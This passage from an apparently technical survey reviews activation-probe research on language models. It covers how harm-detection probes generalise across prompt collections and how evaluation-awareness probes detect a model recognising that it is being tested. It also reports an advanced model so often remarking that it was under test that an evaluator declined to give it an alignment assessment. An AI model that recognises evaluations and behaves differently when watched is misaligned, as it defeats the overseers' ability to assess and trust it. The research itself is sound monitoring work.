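AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used it to compare results across 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts, holding out one whole collection at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same collections and 0.912 when the test collection was held out. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. Probes trained on many collections therefore rank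 requests from a new collection less accurately, but they keep much of their ability to do so.

The task is difficult partly because most collections contain either only harmful or only harmless prompts. Any sign of a prompt's source, such as email formatting, then reveals whether it is harmful. Fomin trained a classifier that identified a prompt's source from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Standard methods for getting classifiers to ignore such clues didn't close the gap.

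Even a nearly untrained network can contain enough clues for a harm probe to score well. Maruyama and Pace's *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports results for 39 checkpoints of the Olmo 3 model, with harm probes scoring about 0.9 at the first checkpoint, near random initialisation. With reworded test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose gradually during training. This is an exploratory forum post, but it suggests that pretraining builds some representation of harm, and that the usual tests can't distinguish it from vocabulary.

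*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and similar phrasing. A probe can score a harmful request above its harmless partner even when the two groups' scores overlap across topics. If a harmful question about locks scores 3 and its partner 2, while a harmful question about medicines scores 1 and its partner 0, the probe ranks both pairs correctly. But any threshold low enough to catch both harmful questions also blocks the harmless one about locks.

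### Asking before reading

Some of these failures come from when the probe reads the model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets the probe hadn't seen in training, average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which was already close to the maximum. Llama's score on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

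The instruction didn't have to mention harm. Telling the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well. For Llama, adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference. David and Fomin suggest that an instruction to classify brings the signs of malice from different sources into a common direction. On this account, the information was already there, but its form varied too much between collections for a single probe to detect it.

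Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked the models whether requests were harmful. The models were right 96.5–100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the probes had failed. But these scores cover only openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, so it isn't clear how well the models would do on the questions about bread or Python.

Post-training doesn't seem to explain the probes' failures. In one comparison, probes trained on BeaverTails got 33–47% of AdvBench right on base models and 34–43% on the versions trained to follow instructions.

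### Recognising a test

The best-studied situation without a precedent is a model recognising that someone is testing it. Parts of this are familiar, because people write about exams, fire drills and inspectors who pose as customers, and recent web text includes discussions of AI evaluations and even the test questions. But to apply any of this to itself, a model has to represent something about its own situation, not just about a kind of text.

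*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from pairs of short dialogues that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the model answers yes in one version and no in the other. Each probe's direction is the difference in average activations between the two versions, the same method Karvonen used for chess skill. The paper built a probe for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and compared the best of these 480 probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to models of different sizes and reports that the signal grows with model size.

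Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived their direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested whether the direction separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, the AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer, although it was below chance at some other layers.

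The direction was a poor guide to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign that it suspected a test. Whether an answer did show such signs was barely related to the probe's score, and in four of the six models the strongest correlation was no higher than for random directions. Yet adding the direction to the activations made models mention being evaluated more often. They can evidently use this information, but seldom do so without help. (More advanced models mention it much more. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of one because it so often wrote that it was being tested.)

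Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of two Olmo 3 models to find out where the ability comes from. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. The separation improved considerably after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations, and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed at that stage. Its cosine similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, compared with at least 0.998 between the later stages.

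Prediction therefore seems to provide part of the ability, and post-training strengthens it. But the test may not measure the ability that matters. Benchmark questions read very differently from real users' messages, and telling them apart helps a model predict text. A base model could do that without representing anything about itself. Training a model on a corpus without any text about AI evaluations, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, would better test whether the ability depends on such text.

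Newer results make it doubtful that the early probes found a general direction for being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would output a marker of test awareness. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45–0.56, about the same as guessing. One of these four reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have suggested that it worked.

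### What a probe can establish about rare cases

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because it tests only one way of reading one part of the model. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on requests that the same models classified almost perfectly when asked. The evidence that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked knowledge is much stronger, because several methods agreed. The models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and they remained poor at such questions after attempts to draw the knowledge out with prompts or further training.

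A successful probe can miss rare cases for a different reason. Suppose 1% of the dangerous messages in a test set are hints like the one about the passwords, and the rest are openly dangerous. A probe that misses every hint but catches all the rest still catches 99% of the dangerous messages.

Having few training examples may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples improved the results, and larger models tended to need fewer positive ones. But the models had probably read a lot of spam in pretraining. If a warning sign is rare in the pretraining corpus, the model may have no clear representation of it for a probe to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success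 with spam doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

A direct test would use pairs of coding questions that differ only in whether they contain a hint of suicide. The hints would avoid the usual words for suicide, and half the harmless versions would mention a holiday, so that the probe couldn't identify the hints just by detecting that the user will be away. The probe would not have been trained on hints of this kind. Even if it detected all 30 hints in such a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.
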